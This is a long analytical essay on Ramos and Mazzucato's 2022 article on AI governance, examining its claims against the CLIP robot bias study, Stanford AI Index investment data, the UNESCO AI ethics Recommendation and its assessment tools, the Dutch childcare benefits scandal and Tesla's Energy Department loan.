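# Mariana Mazzucato and Gabriela Ramos on AI in the Common Interest

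## The December 2022 article and its argument

*AI in the Common Interest*, by Gabriela Ramos and Mariana Mazzucato, is a short opinion article about who should direct the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Ramos and Mazzucato argue that governments have let technology companies set and police their own rules for AI, and that this "self-regulation" has to end. They want a shared ethical framework, binding regulation, and governments with the skills and resources to steer the technology themselves. Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers in many countries, published the article on 26 December 2022. The *Jordan Times* ran it the next day. *The Geneva Observer* and a New Zealand news site also carried it, and the *Bangkok Post* printed it as *Fixing, shaping AI is in our common interest*.

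Mazzucato is an economist and the founding director of the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose at University College London. Since *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she has written about the state as an investor that takes early risks on new technology and then lets private firms keep most of the reward. The usual example is the smartphone, whose touchscreen, GPS and voice assistant all go back to publicly funded research, as the economist Luigi Zingales said when he interviewed her in September 2026 for Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*. Mazzucato concludes that governments should shape markets by choosing a direction for innovation in advance, whereas most economists would have them step in only when a market fails.

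Ramos came to the subject through international organisations. She had been chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and its negotiator at the G20 and G7. In 2022 she was Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. There she oversaw the development of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The article presents the Recommendation as a model, so Ramos is commending work that she led. She has since left UNESCO, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos* lists her as a research affiliate of the initiative.

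### From the promise of AI to a public mission

Ramos and Mazzucato begin with the technology news of 2022. Elon Musk had bought Twitter and dismissed most of its content moderators, and the company planned to rely on AI instead. Meta employees had built a program that beat most people at the strategy game Diplomacy. Officials in Shenzhen were using digital models of thousands of connected devices to manage traffic and energy use, and ChatGPT had led commentators to declare the college essay dead. Ramos and Mazzucato ask who is in charge of these developments and who should be.

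Mazzucato and Ramos grant that AI can do a great deal of good. They say it can make farming more efficient, improve the use of renewable energy, help prepare for natural disasters, and make diagnosis more accurate when doctors add their own assessment. They give no figures, but these are hardly necessary to their argument, since few opponents of regulation would dispute the benefits.

A more important claim is that without effective rules, AI is likely to create new inequalities and deepen old ones. Mazzucato and Ramos support this claim with examples. They cite an experiment in which robots behaved in racist and sexist ways, warn that algorithms for managing welfare benefits may discriminate against families in need, and point to governments that use facial recognition to watch dissidents. Only the robot experiment is a specific finding. The surveillance example supports the case for rules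 but complicates the case for a stronger state, because the state is the offender. Mazzucato and Ramos recognize this difficulty and ask for ethical limits on the public sector's use of AI, but they do not explain who would enforce those limits against a government that ignored them.

Ramos and Mazzucato next argue that a few powerful players in a few places dominate AI and the data behind it. The one figure they give in support is that 80% of private AI investment went to the United States and China. They add that "massive public investment" also helps pay for AI and that such money ought to serve everyone, but they give no evidence for the size of the public contribution.

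Mazzucato and Ramos argue for acting early by analogy with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when, they say, governments had left markets alone and taxpayers paid for the rescue afterwards. The banking crisis fits this argument well, but the pandemic fits it less well because no failure of corporate self-governance produced the virus, although unprepared governments certainly paid more for it. Mazzucato and Ramos add that with AI a late rescue might not work at all, citing a remark in *The Economist* that developers are often surprised by the power of what they have built. That remark is thin support for a claim about irreversible harm, but they write only that nobody knows whether intervention after the fact would be enough.

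Mazzucato and Ramos then propose a remedy, an "ethical by design" AI mission. Mazzucato uses "mission" to mean a public goal around which a government organises its funding and its choice of partners. Regulation would support this mission, as would capable governments, meaning those that can build, buy and oversee AI without depending on the firms they supervise. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) later put this more plainly than the article does, arguing that regulation is necessary but insufficient, so governments must also take an active part in developing AI.

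With these pillars in place, Ramos and Mazzucato write, the private sector "can and will" join the effort. They don't argue for this claim, though much of their argument depends on it. If companies left to themselves follow their shareholders' interest, something has to make joining serve that interest. The article proposes some measures that might do so, including conditions on public funding and a duty on large technology firms to be more open. It also proposes "picking the willing", which means investing alongside companies that accept the government's mission. This gives a government a way to choose its partners, but it doesn't address what to do about a powerful company that doesn't want to take part.

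### The robots

Ramos and Mazzucato describe the experiment in one sentence and do not name it. It is almost certainly the one in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, which Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) presented at a computing conference in Seoul that June. Ramos and Mazzucato write that the robots "became" racist and sexist, and press coverage used nearly the same words, as in Landymore's *Scientists Alarmed When Robot Immediately Becomes Racist and Sexist* and Personal Finance's *These robots were trained on AI. They became racist and sexist*.

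Hundt and colleagues tested an existing program for controlling a robot arm. It relied on CLIP, a neural network that matches pictures to captions, which OpenAI had trained on captioned images from the internet. In a computer simulation, the arm stood over two blocks and an empty cardboard box. Each block carried a passport-style photograph from the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and sex. The arm received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Across the 62 commands, the description of the block ranged from colours and the neutral word "person" to jobs, religions, slurs and "criminal". The researchers ran about 1.3 million trials and logged which blocks ended up in the box.

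Nothing in a portrait shows whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the researchers counted it as a success when the arm did not act, which happened in 33% of trials. Across all commands, the arm packed blocks with men's faces in about half of the runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%, and it packed Black women's faces least often. When the command changed from "person" to "criminal", it picked Black men's faces roughly 10% more often. It similarly picked Latino men's faces more often when the command was "janitor". The arm was less likely to pick women of any group when the command was "doctor", and more likely to pick Black and Latina women when it was "homemaker".

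Hundt and colleagues stress that 27 of the 28 possible pairs of groups differed significantly. The size of the gaps is more informative, because with over a million trials even a difference of less than one percentage point is statistically significant. Some gaps were still large, and the widest, between Black women and Asian men, was nearly 12 points.

The robots acted on associations that CLIP had already absorbed from its training data, so "became" is the wrong word; they did not turn prejudiced through use. They were also virtual, and the researchers audited one of several control programs that use CLIP. The experiment therefore supports the claim Ramos and Mazzucato use to introduce it, that AI systems can reproduce unfair social biases, but it does not measure any effect on inequality in society.

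The history behind the experiment supports their case better than the result they cite. OpenAI had released CLIP with a notice that put every deployed use out of scope and warned that untested deployment could do harm. Several robotics groups built on CLIP regardless. Only one of their papers raised the possibility of unchecked bias, in an appendix. Three of the methods appeared at the same robotics conference in 2021, and Hundt and colleagues found from the public reviews that no reviewer had mentioned stereotypes. These were research projects, not products, but OpenAI had written a sensible rule that nobody building on CLIP had to follow. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) has since raised the same concern about robots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

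### The money

The article gives no source for the 80% figure either, but it matches the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The report puts private investment in AI companies from 2013 to 2021 at $149.0 billion in the United States and $61.9 billion in China. Together, the two countries account for 79.8% of the total for the fifteen countries listed. Their share of world investment would be slightly lower, because the list omits smaller countries.

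Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) allows the same calculation with newer data:

| Private AI investment | United States | China | Both, as a share of the fifteen largest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2021 | $149.0bn | $61.9bn | 80% |
| 2025 alone | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 89% |
| 2013–2025 | $757.3bn | $131.8bn | 84% |

The United States and China received about 87% of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025, with the United States alone receiving 83%. The concentration that worried Ramos and Mazzucato has therefore grown, but China no longer accounts for much of it. American private investment was a little over twice China's in the earlier period and 23 times China's in 2025. Part of this gap arises because the figures exclude Chinese state investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between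 2000 and 2023.

A country's total is weak evidence about "a few powerful players". Between 2013 and 2021 investors funded 3,234 new AI companies in the United States and 940 in China, which looks like a crowded market. The later data are more relevant to Mazzucato and Ramos's point. In 2025 there were 28 funding rounds of more than $1 billion, and most of the money went through a small number of deals, including one in which OpenAI raised $40 billion.

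The phrase "massive public investment" is easier to defend for China than for the United States. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts US federal spending on AI-related contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investment over the same years was roughly $471 billion, calculated by subtracting the 2025 figure from the longer total, so the government spent about four dollars for every hundred from private investors. This count leaves out the decades of publicly funded computer science before 2013, the kind of spending that Mazzucato's work on the state as investor emphasises. The American ratio also matters for the remedy. Past research may give the public a moral claim on the industry's profits, but a government can attach conditions only to money it has yet to hand over, and the best-funded AI companies may not need that money.

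### What the common good is, and who decides

Ramos and Mazzucato use "common interest", "common good" and "public interest" more or less interchangeably and define none of them. They come closest to a definition when they contrast these terms with policy that serves only shareholders. Mazzucato later worked out a definition on her own, first in the paper *Governing the economics of the common good* (Mazzucato 2024, published online in 2023) and then in her book *The Common Good Economy* (2026).

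Economists normally use the idea of a public good to explain why a government should step in when private firms supply too little of something, such as clean water or basic research. Mazzucato objects that a government which thinks this way can only react. She told Chicago Booth Review that the common good is "an objective, it's not a correction", and that how people and institutions treat each other while pursuing it matters as much as the goal. In an interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, she listed five elements of a common-good economy: purpose; participation, with goals set through a shared process rather than from the top down; shared learning; access and rewards for all; and transparency with accountability.

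The 2022 article already covers most of that list. The mission supplies a purpose, and Ramos and Mazzucato also want departments to share information, the public to share in the returns on its investment, and large technology companies to open themselves to scrutiny. The exception is participation. Ramos and Mazzucato call for "inclusive" governance but say nothing more about how citizens would help to choose the mission.

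The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has criticised AI governance on this point, though he addresses the field as a whole and not this article. Coeckelbergh (2024) observes that nearly everyone, including the United Nations and companies such as OpenAI, says that AI should serve the common good. They agree only while the terms stay general. People who all favour fairness and security can still disagree about what these require, which communities and generations count, and how far the state should restrict private profit. Coeckelbergh complains that policymakers and companies skip this debate and go straight from a vague ideal to legal texts and technical fixes. He calls this a "technocratic shortcut" that leaves citizens out, and gives the closed final negotiations on the EU's AI Act as an example. He accepts that procedure is not everything and that a society can agree on some broad goods in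 advance, but he wants citizens to deliberate about what those goods mean, for instance in citizens' assemblies, and to be able to contest the result.

Mazzucato partly answers this in her later work. If participation is part of the definition of the common good, a mission that officials and experts draw up alone fails her own test, however worthy its aim. She and Coeckelbergh are close on this point, but they may still differ over what happens when participants disagree. A mission needs a settled direction so that firms and ministries can plan around it, whereas Coeckelbergh wants the direction to stay open to challenge. A commitment to participation does not by itself determine who takes part, who makes the final decision, or whether a later majority may drop the mission.

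Zingales made a blunter objection in the podcast. He said that every lobbyist in Washington has a story about how a client serves the common good, and that Mazzucato wants markets redesigned by a government that companies keep capturing. In her paper, Mazzucato treats the assumption that the state is always at risk of capture as one of the beliefs that hold economics back. She and Ramos are more worried about capture in the 2022 article, where they warn that companies "can easily capture the agenda" of a public-private partnership when its terms are weak. They propose a better contract as protection, but a captured government would have little reason to write one.

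## The UNESCO Recommendation: what it asks and what governments have done

The shared ethical framework that Ramos and Mazzucato want already existed when they wrote. On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which has 141 numbered paragraphs. Unlike a convention, a UNESCO recommendation creates no treaty obligations, so a government can ignore it without breaking the law.

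### The negotiation

UNESCO's member states asked for the Recommendation in November 2019. In March 2020 the director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts, who had a first version by May. After a public consultation that summer, they sent governments UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states took part in the negotiating sessions of April and June 2021, a little over half of those that later adopted the Recommendation. Between the two sessions, delegates spent twelve days and more than forty hours on some 300 amendments.

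The Recommendation is not binding, but states still argued over it at length, including over whether to call it voluntary. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought them superfluous in a non-binding text, but they agreed. When the talks reached the role of companies, other states resisted softening the language much further, partly because the previous paragraph already said "voluntary".

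Russia also wanted UNESCO to provide its assessment tools only on request, and it thought evaluating countries was not UNESCO's role. Ramos, the assistant director-general responsible, told the meeting that such tools were part of the agency's mandate. Other delegates pointed out that the draft already limited the help to "interested" states.

Some of the bargaining weakened the text. Delegates dropped the word "right" for access to information and for being told about algorithmic processing, but kept it for privacy. Iran and Russia tried and failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights.

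The United States attended only as an observer, like the Holy See, and had no vote on the Recommendation because it had withdrawn from UNESCO in 2017. It rejoined in 2023 and is still a member in early December 2026, but it is leaving again. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported that the White House objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, a date that Agence France-Presse repeated this September in Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026).

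UNESCO can probably absorb the financial loss from the American withdrawal, since the American share of its budget had fallen to 8%. The political loss is more awkward, because the United States receives most of the world's private AI investment. Still, the Recommendation is voluntary for members and non-members alike, so an American government that wanted to follow it could do so from outside UNESCO.

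### From principles to paragraphs

The Recommendation starts with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It then sets out ten principles, including proportionality, privacy, human oversight and transparency. The longest part covers eleven policy areas, such as data, health, gender and culture, and most of its paragraphs begin with "Member States should".

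Under paragraph 26, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on sound science. Humans should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. The paragraph also contains the Recommendation's best-known sentence, that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their conduct across many parts of life and treating them accordingly. UNESCO defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can accept the sentence and deny that its cameras amount to mass surveillance.

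The record of the talks makes the sentence banning social scoring and mass surveillance look even weaker. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Geingos of Namibia, noted each state's reservations, including a Russian complaint about the capital letters in "Ethical Impact Assessment". Her report lists no reservation about social scoring or mass surveillance. China, whose police use facial recognition on a large scale, was among the states that adopted the text, Computer Weekly reported. Governments that objected to such minor details would presumably have objected to the ban too if they had expected it to restrain them.

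Paragraphs 50 to 53 cover checks on a system before it does harm. States should introduce impact assessments that cover human rights, labour, the environment and vulnerable groups. Developers should test any system identified as a potential risk to human rights before they put it on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. The text does not specify who identifies these systems. A law on these lines would still give some force to warnings like the one OpenAI attached to CLIP, but it would not have applied to the robot projects that ignored that warning, because none of them was put on the market.

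Paragraph 55 is closest to the article's demand for an end to self-regulation. Under it, states should investigate the harm AI causes and secure redress through "strong enforcement mechanisms". They should also build up their own institutions to do this, which is a narrower version of the article's call for capable governments.

Paragraph 62 of the Recommendation partly settles who would hold the state itself to ethical limits, which the article leaves open. When a state buys AI for sensitive purposes such as welfare or policing, independent data protection authorities and other oversight bodies should monitor the AI's social and economic effects. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should also assess their own systems, and the state should prohibit any use that would violate its human rights obligations. This could work well in a country with independent regulators and courts, but elsewhere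 the government would be appointing its own supervisor.

Paragraph 68 covers liability. States should ensure that a person or organisation is always ultimately responsible for what an AI system does, and they should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Otherwise, the maker of an AI system might leave an injured person to sue the system, which owns nothing. Most delegations strongly supported the rule, but Japan asked the meeting to leave the question open because there was no international consensus and the issue might matter later.

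Paragraph 120 addresses the "few powerful players" that worried Ramos and Mazzucato. States should act against the abuse of dominant positions, including monopolies, in data, research, technology or markets. The Recommendation does not specify a remedy, such as breaking up a company or forcing it to share data. Under a more unusual rule on exports, a developer from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when selling to a country that has none. For a poor country with no AI law, that rule could matter more than the general language on competition, if someone in the exporting country enforced it.

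The Recommendation still leaves room for self-governance. Paragraph 56 encourages "soft governance", such as certification schemes. Under paragraph 58, governments should encourage companies to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer. Under paragraph 77, they should encourage companies to share data but are not asked to require it. UNESCO's members included these milder measures alongside the call for enforcement and left each government to decide how to combine them.

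### The returns on public money

The Recommendation has no counterpart to the article's proposal that the public should share in the returns on its investment, though several paragraphs come close. One objective is "the sharing of benefits", but this mainly concerns access to AI, especially for poorer countries. Paragraph 28 gives technologically advanced countries a responsibility to show solidarity with the rest. Paragraph 118 mentions "new taxation forms" among possible ways to help workers displaced by AI. Such taxes might pass some of the industry's gains to the public, whether or not a company had taken public money.

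Two other paragraphs are closer to what Mazzucato means by conditions on public funding. Under paragraph 75, governments should promote open repositories for publicly funded data and source code, which would let the public use what it paid for but not give it a share of the profit. Under paragraph 91, states should direct public innovation funds to programmes and companies with clear gender representation. This is fully a condition on public money, but its purpose is equality in the workforce. The Recommendation does not provide for public shareholdings, royalties or a duty to reinvest, so Ramos and Mazzucato went beyond their model on this point.

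### Two tools for applying the text

To help governments start following the Recommendation's 141 paragraphs, UNESCO launched two tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, less than two weeks before the article appeared. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is for assessing a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is for assessing a particular AI system.

To create the RAM, UNESCO's staff and a group of outside experts broke the Recommendation down into more concrete indicators, as UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains. The indicators fall under five headings: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. An assessment examines whether existing laws are adequate and how much technical skill public servants and institutions have, according to IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*.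 A local partner usually gathers the material with the government's cooperation and consults officials, companies, academics and civil society. The assessment produces a report with policy recommendations, which the government does not have to follow.

The EIA puts paragraphs 50 to 53 of the Recommendation into practice. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI systems for public bodies. They first describe the system, its purpose and the people it will affect, then check it against each of the Recommendation's principles. The assessment should cover benefits as well as risks and set out how to prevent or reduce harm. The Recommendation also says outsiders should review the system, the public should be able to see the assessment "where appropriate", and monitoring should continue once the system is in use. An honest assessment might lead an official not to buy, which potentially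 makes the EIA the more effective tool. But this depends on the state making it compulsory, because an agency that has already decided to buy has little reason to look for objections.

### Chile goes first

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM and publish its report. Foresight, a Chilean consultancy under contract to UNESCO, carried it out with the science ministry in four phases over less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of the Latin American AI index.

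Most of the findings were about the state. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reported that Chilean ministries had trouble coordinating on the quality and governance of data, and so could not share information quickly and securely. Chile had no policy linking AI and the environment. The assessment also found large gaps in knowledge about how the public sector governed technology, and little information on how technology affected women, children and sexual minorities.

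In May 2024 the Chilean government updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. Both came after the assessment, and officials could draw on it when they argued for new rules. But Chile had adopted an AI policy in 2021, before any RAM existed, and its bill sorts AI systems by level of risk in much the same way as the EU's AI Act. The assessment may have led the government to act sooner, but there is less reason to credit it with the bill's design or to think Chile would have done nothing without it.

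Assessments elsewhere found similar shortages. In Kenya, UNESCO found that 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, against 44% in towns, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In South Africa, only 15% of the population had basic computing skills, compared with about 44% worldwide. Indonesia was spending 0.2% of its national income on research and development. These figures bear on the article's second demand, for capable governments, far more than on whether technology companies write their own rules. They suggest that officials in many countries would have few means of applying a strict AI law.

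India's report is too recent to have changed much. UNESCO and the Indian IT ministry released it at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026, after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society (Digital Watch, *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*). An Indian law firm was the implementing partner. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded the work (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*).

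### Started and finished

In November 2025 UNESCO said more than 70 countries were implementing the RAM, up from about 50 in indicelatam.cl's earlier account. That total includes both countries that have barely begun and countries that have published a report. Khaled el-Enany, who succeeded Azoulay as director-general, told Agence France-Presse in September 2026 that UNESCO was working with over 80 governments to prepare them for AI. His figure is the most recent, but it covers the agency's work on the ground in general and is not a count of assessments.

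Fewer countries have completed the assessment. They include Chile, India and El Salvador. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the country's AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. UNESCO has also released findings from Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Kazakhstan was only starting its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The UN Development Programme runs a separate series of national AI assessments. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 completed studies and mentions ten more under way.

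The pace of assessments depends a good deal on donors. Of the countries in UNESCO's count, Japan has funded assessments in 24 and the McGovern Foundation in 15, including some still in progress, while the European Commission is funding trials of both the RAM and the EIA in 18. Some countries may be counted under more than one donor.

A finished report shows that a government allowed an examination, but it does not show that the government changed anything. UNESCO's members foresaw this problem. Paragraph 131 of the Recommendation provides for a method of evaluating AI ethics policies before and after they take effect, and Azoulay said at the adoption, in a statement reposted by Beijing Normal University, that UNESCO would ask states to report regularly on their progress. In these reports governments describe their own conduct, and the Recommendation has no penalty for a report that is late,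 flattering or missing. A list of laws passed, systems withdrawn and people compensated would be more useful evidence, provided there was some reason to think that the Recommendation contributed to those results.

### Can a voluntary text end voluntary rules?

Ramos and Mazzucato object to self-regulation because companies can ignore rules that nobody enforces. On its face, the UNESCO Recommendation they use as a model is a poor solution, because governments can ignore it in the same way, and some that welcomed it do what it rules out.

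The Recommendation is not binding, but national laws based on it would bind companies. UNESCO addressed it to states, and its members agreed to take "whatever legislative or other measures may be required" to give it effect. A binding treaty would have taken longer to negotiate and would probably have lost many of the 193 signatures, or most of its content.

The reply works better for some countries than for others. A government that is willing to regulate but lacks expertise gets a checklist, a diagnosis and a respectable precedent to cite against industry lobbyists. A government influenced by its technology companies can adopt the text, commission a RAM and do nothing more. Where the state itself runs the surveillance, the reply fails altogether, because the state is breaking paragraph 26 and is the only body that could make it law. Citizens and foreign critics can still quote the government's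 commitment back at it, which has some value where people can safely do so.

UNESCO has meanwhile approached companies directly. Its Business Council for Ethics of AI, chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, brings together firms that volunteer to apply the Recommendation in their own work. In February 2024 eight organisations, including Lenovo, Mastercard and Salesforce but not OpenAI or Google, signed an agreement with UNESCO to build its principles into the way they design and use AI. They promised to look for harmful effects and act on what they found. Ramos and Mazzucato might call this picking the willing, but the companies receive no public money and face no sanction if they break their promises, so this is still self-governance, though with better rules.

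## Public capacity and conditions on public money

A government that wants more than promises from technology companies has to know enough about AI to bargain with them. Ramos and Mazzucato think governments have invested too little in this knowledge, and they blame outsourcing for part of the problem. They don't explain how outsourcing contributes, but it is easy to imagine. When a ministry hires a contractor to build a system, the contractor's staff gain the experience of building it. When the contract ends, the ministry is poorly placed to run the system, judge the next bid or notice problems, so it hires the contractor again.

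Ramos and Mazzucato want governments to be able to develop AI for "sensitive systems" without relying on private firms. They also want common data formats and measures so that departments can share information, which Chilean ministries were struggling to do when UNESCO examined them. Ramos and Mazzucato accept that governments will have to work with companies because companies hold so much of the expertise, but they want governments to act as co-investors who attach conditions to their money.

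Mazzucato and Ramos don't define "sensitive". Software that decides who loses a welfare payment surely counts, and a booking system for a public swimming pool doesn't, but many systems in hospitals, schools and tax offices fall somewhere in between.

Mazzucato returned to the loss of expertise in *Resisting Digital Feudalism* (2025), an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles. She attributes the loss to better pay at private companies and to governments' decades of handing work to consultants. She asks what will happen once five companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and wants governments to regulate AI now, while the technology and the ways of making money from it are still changing. The two causes need different remedies, because a ministry that dismissed its consultants without raising its engineers' pay could end up without consultants or engineers.

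The theory behind the 2022 article comes from *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, a working paper that Mazzucato published that July with Marietje Schaake, Seb Krier and Josh Entsminger. They argue that countries are racing to lead in AI and should choose its direction more deliberately. They want governments to apply Mazzucato's market shaping to AI, so that public and private efforts both put the public interest first. They argue partly from history, noting that the US government has paid for AI research since the 1950s and that its early spending on computing capacity prepared the ground for today's tools.

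A government can shape a market without designing the product. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) take the Apollo programme as their model. The US government set the goal, a return trip to the Moon within a short time, and left open how to achieve it. It paid contractors a fixed price, with incentives for quality and innovation. This approach only works if officials can tell a good solution from a bad one, which is why Mazzucato's missions depend on public capacity.

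### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Ramos and Mazzucato give no example to support their warning about welfare algorithms, but the Dutch tax authority had already done something close to what they describe. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the case in detail.

The Dutch state refunds part of what working or studying parents spend on childcare, from a third for well-off families to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so an honest family can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authority began to score applications with a "risk classification model", which estimated how likely each one was to contain errors. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores. The model also learned from experience, changing how it worked without a programmer's instructions.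 When an application scored high, the authority stopped the family's payments and sent the file to an official, who could not see what had produced the score.

Officials then applied harsh rules. A missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare bill was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families owed the most because they had received the most. Debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and some parents lost their jobs, homes or marriages. Many parents asked what they had done wrong and got no answer.

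Nobody knows exactly how many people the tax authority harmed. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. Amnesty International also counts about 70,000 children who had received compensation. These are counts of claims and payments, and some of the payments were probably mistakes. The newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, so real victims waited longer.

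Many are still waiting. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that one foundation handling claims for extra compensation completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. The following week, the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) submitted *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of questions to the government about the ruling.

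Outsourcing does not seem to have caused the scandal. Amnesty International attributes it to "improper government actions" and describes the programmers as the tax authority's own. The tax authority also had a bad incentive unrelated to contractors. It had to show that the money it seized covered the cost of its fraud detection, so it had a reason to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

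A government can therefore keep control of a sensitive system, as Ramos and Mazzucato recommend, and still do great harm with it. The tax authority never assessed the risk to human rights before using the model, and no outside body had binding powers to make it do so. Independent oversight of the kind in paragraph 62 of the UNESCO Recommendation might have helped more than in-house engineers. The Dutch data protection authority eventually found that the tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as set out in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), eight years after the tax authority adopted the model. By then the state had paid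 victims at least €570 million.

The case gives some support to a different part of the argument. Public capacity includes overseeing a system as well as owning it, and officials who couldn't see why a family had a high score could hardly oversee the model. Better oversight of the model would not have been enough, though, because Amnesty International itself calls the model a small part of the scandal. If the tax authority had picked files at random, its rules would still have ruined families, but foreign nationals would probably have made up a smaller share of them.

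### What the public got from Tesla

Mazzucato's example of a bad bargain with a private company is a loan to Tesla. In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, an extract from *The Common Good Economy*, Mazzucato (2026) compares two loan guarantees that the US Department of Energy issued in 2009. Tesla got $465 million and the solar panel maker Solyndra got $500 million. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, leaving the government with the cost and the blame. Tesla succeeded, and the government got "nothing". According to Mazzucato, the government would have received three million Tesla shares only if the company had failed, when it should have received them if the company succeeded.

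In a 2011 filing, Tesla reported that the department held a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 3,090,111 shares at $7.54 each. The department could not use the warrant until December 2018, and the number of shares depended on how much Tesla still owed, so early repayment would reduce that number.

The government could therefore have profited from Tesla's success if Tesla had been slow to repay. But a company whose shares are rising fast has a strong incentive to repay quickly and cancel the warrant, and it can easily raise the money to do so. Tesla's accountants allowed for this by assuming that the company would choose whichever course cost it least, and they valued the warrant at only $6.3 million when Tesla issued it.

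Tesla repaid its loan early, as the accountants had assumed. In March 2013 it agreed with the department to move the final repayment from 2022 to 2017, and the government agreed to give up the warrant if Tesla repaid early. Two months later, Tesla raised about a billion dollars from investors and paid off the remaining $451.8 million. Quartz calculated in *Tesla’s loan payback deprives US of stock options worth $270 million* that the government would have made about $248 million if it could have used the warrant that week.

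The loss would be much bigger at Mazzucato's own share prices. She puts Tesla's 2013 price at between $258 and $479, which would have made the warrant worth between $774 million and $1.46 billion. Those prices cannot be right for 2013 as a whole, because Tesla closed at $84.84 one day that May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors to issue more stock, pay off Energy department*. At the lower figure from Quartz, the warrant would have covered about half of the Solyndra loan. Each further $100 on the share price would have added $309 million, so the government could have covered the rest of the loan and more by waiting.

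"Nothing" is also a little unfair, since the public got its money back with interest. Tesla reported rates of 0.9% to 3.4% on the loan, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Repays Entire DoE Loan, Taxpayers MAKE $26 Million On The Deal* put the total interest and exit payments at about $26 million. That is a modest return for lending to a company that lost $396 million in 2012 alone. The loan also helped to finance the Model S, which served the programme's purpose of getting electric cars built.

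The journalist Scott Woolley argued in *Slate* that the missed profit made Tesla a worse deal for taxpayers than Solyndra. Grist called that argument "goofy", and Woolley does count a gain the government never had as a loss. Mazzucato's more modest claim, that a warrant outlasting the loan would have let the public share in Tesla's success, holds despite her mistakes about the details. It is harder to know whether Tesla would have signed such a contract. It did accept other strict terms, including limits on its capital spending and a requirement that Elon Musk, its chief executive, keep a certain amount of stock. But those terms mainly protected the loan, and they cost Tesla's shareholders much less than a lasting public stake would have.

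### Four kinds of condition, and Britain's AI plan

A government can ask for more than a share in the profits. Mazzucato and Rodrik define a conditionality as something a firm must do in return for public support, beyond what the support already pays it to do. If a government subsidises exports, for example, the extra exports are what the subsidy pays for, but a requirement that the exporters train their workers is a condition. Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions into four main types, which are easier to understand when applied to a real investment in AI.

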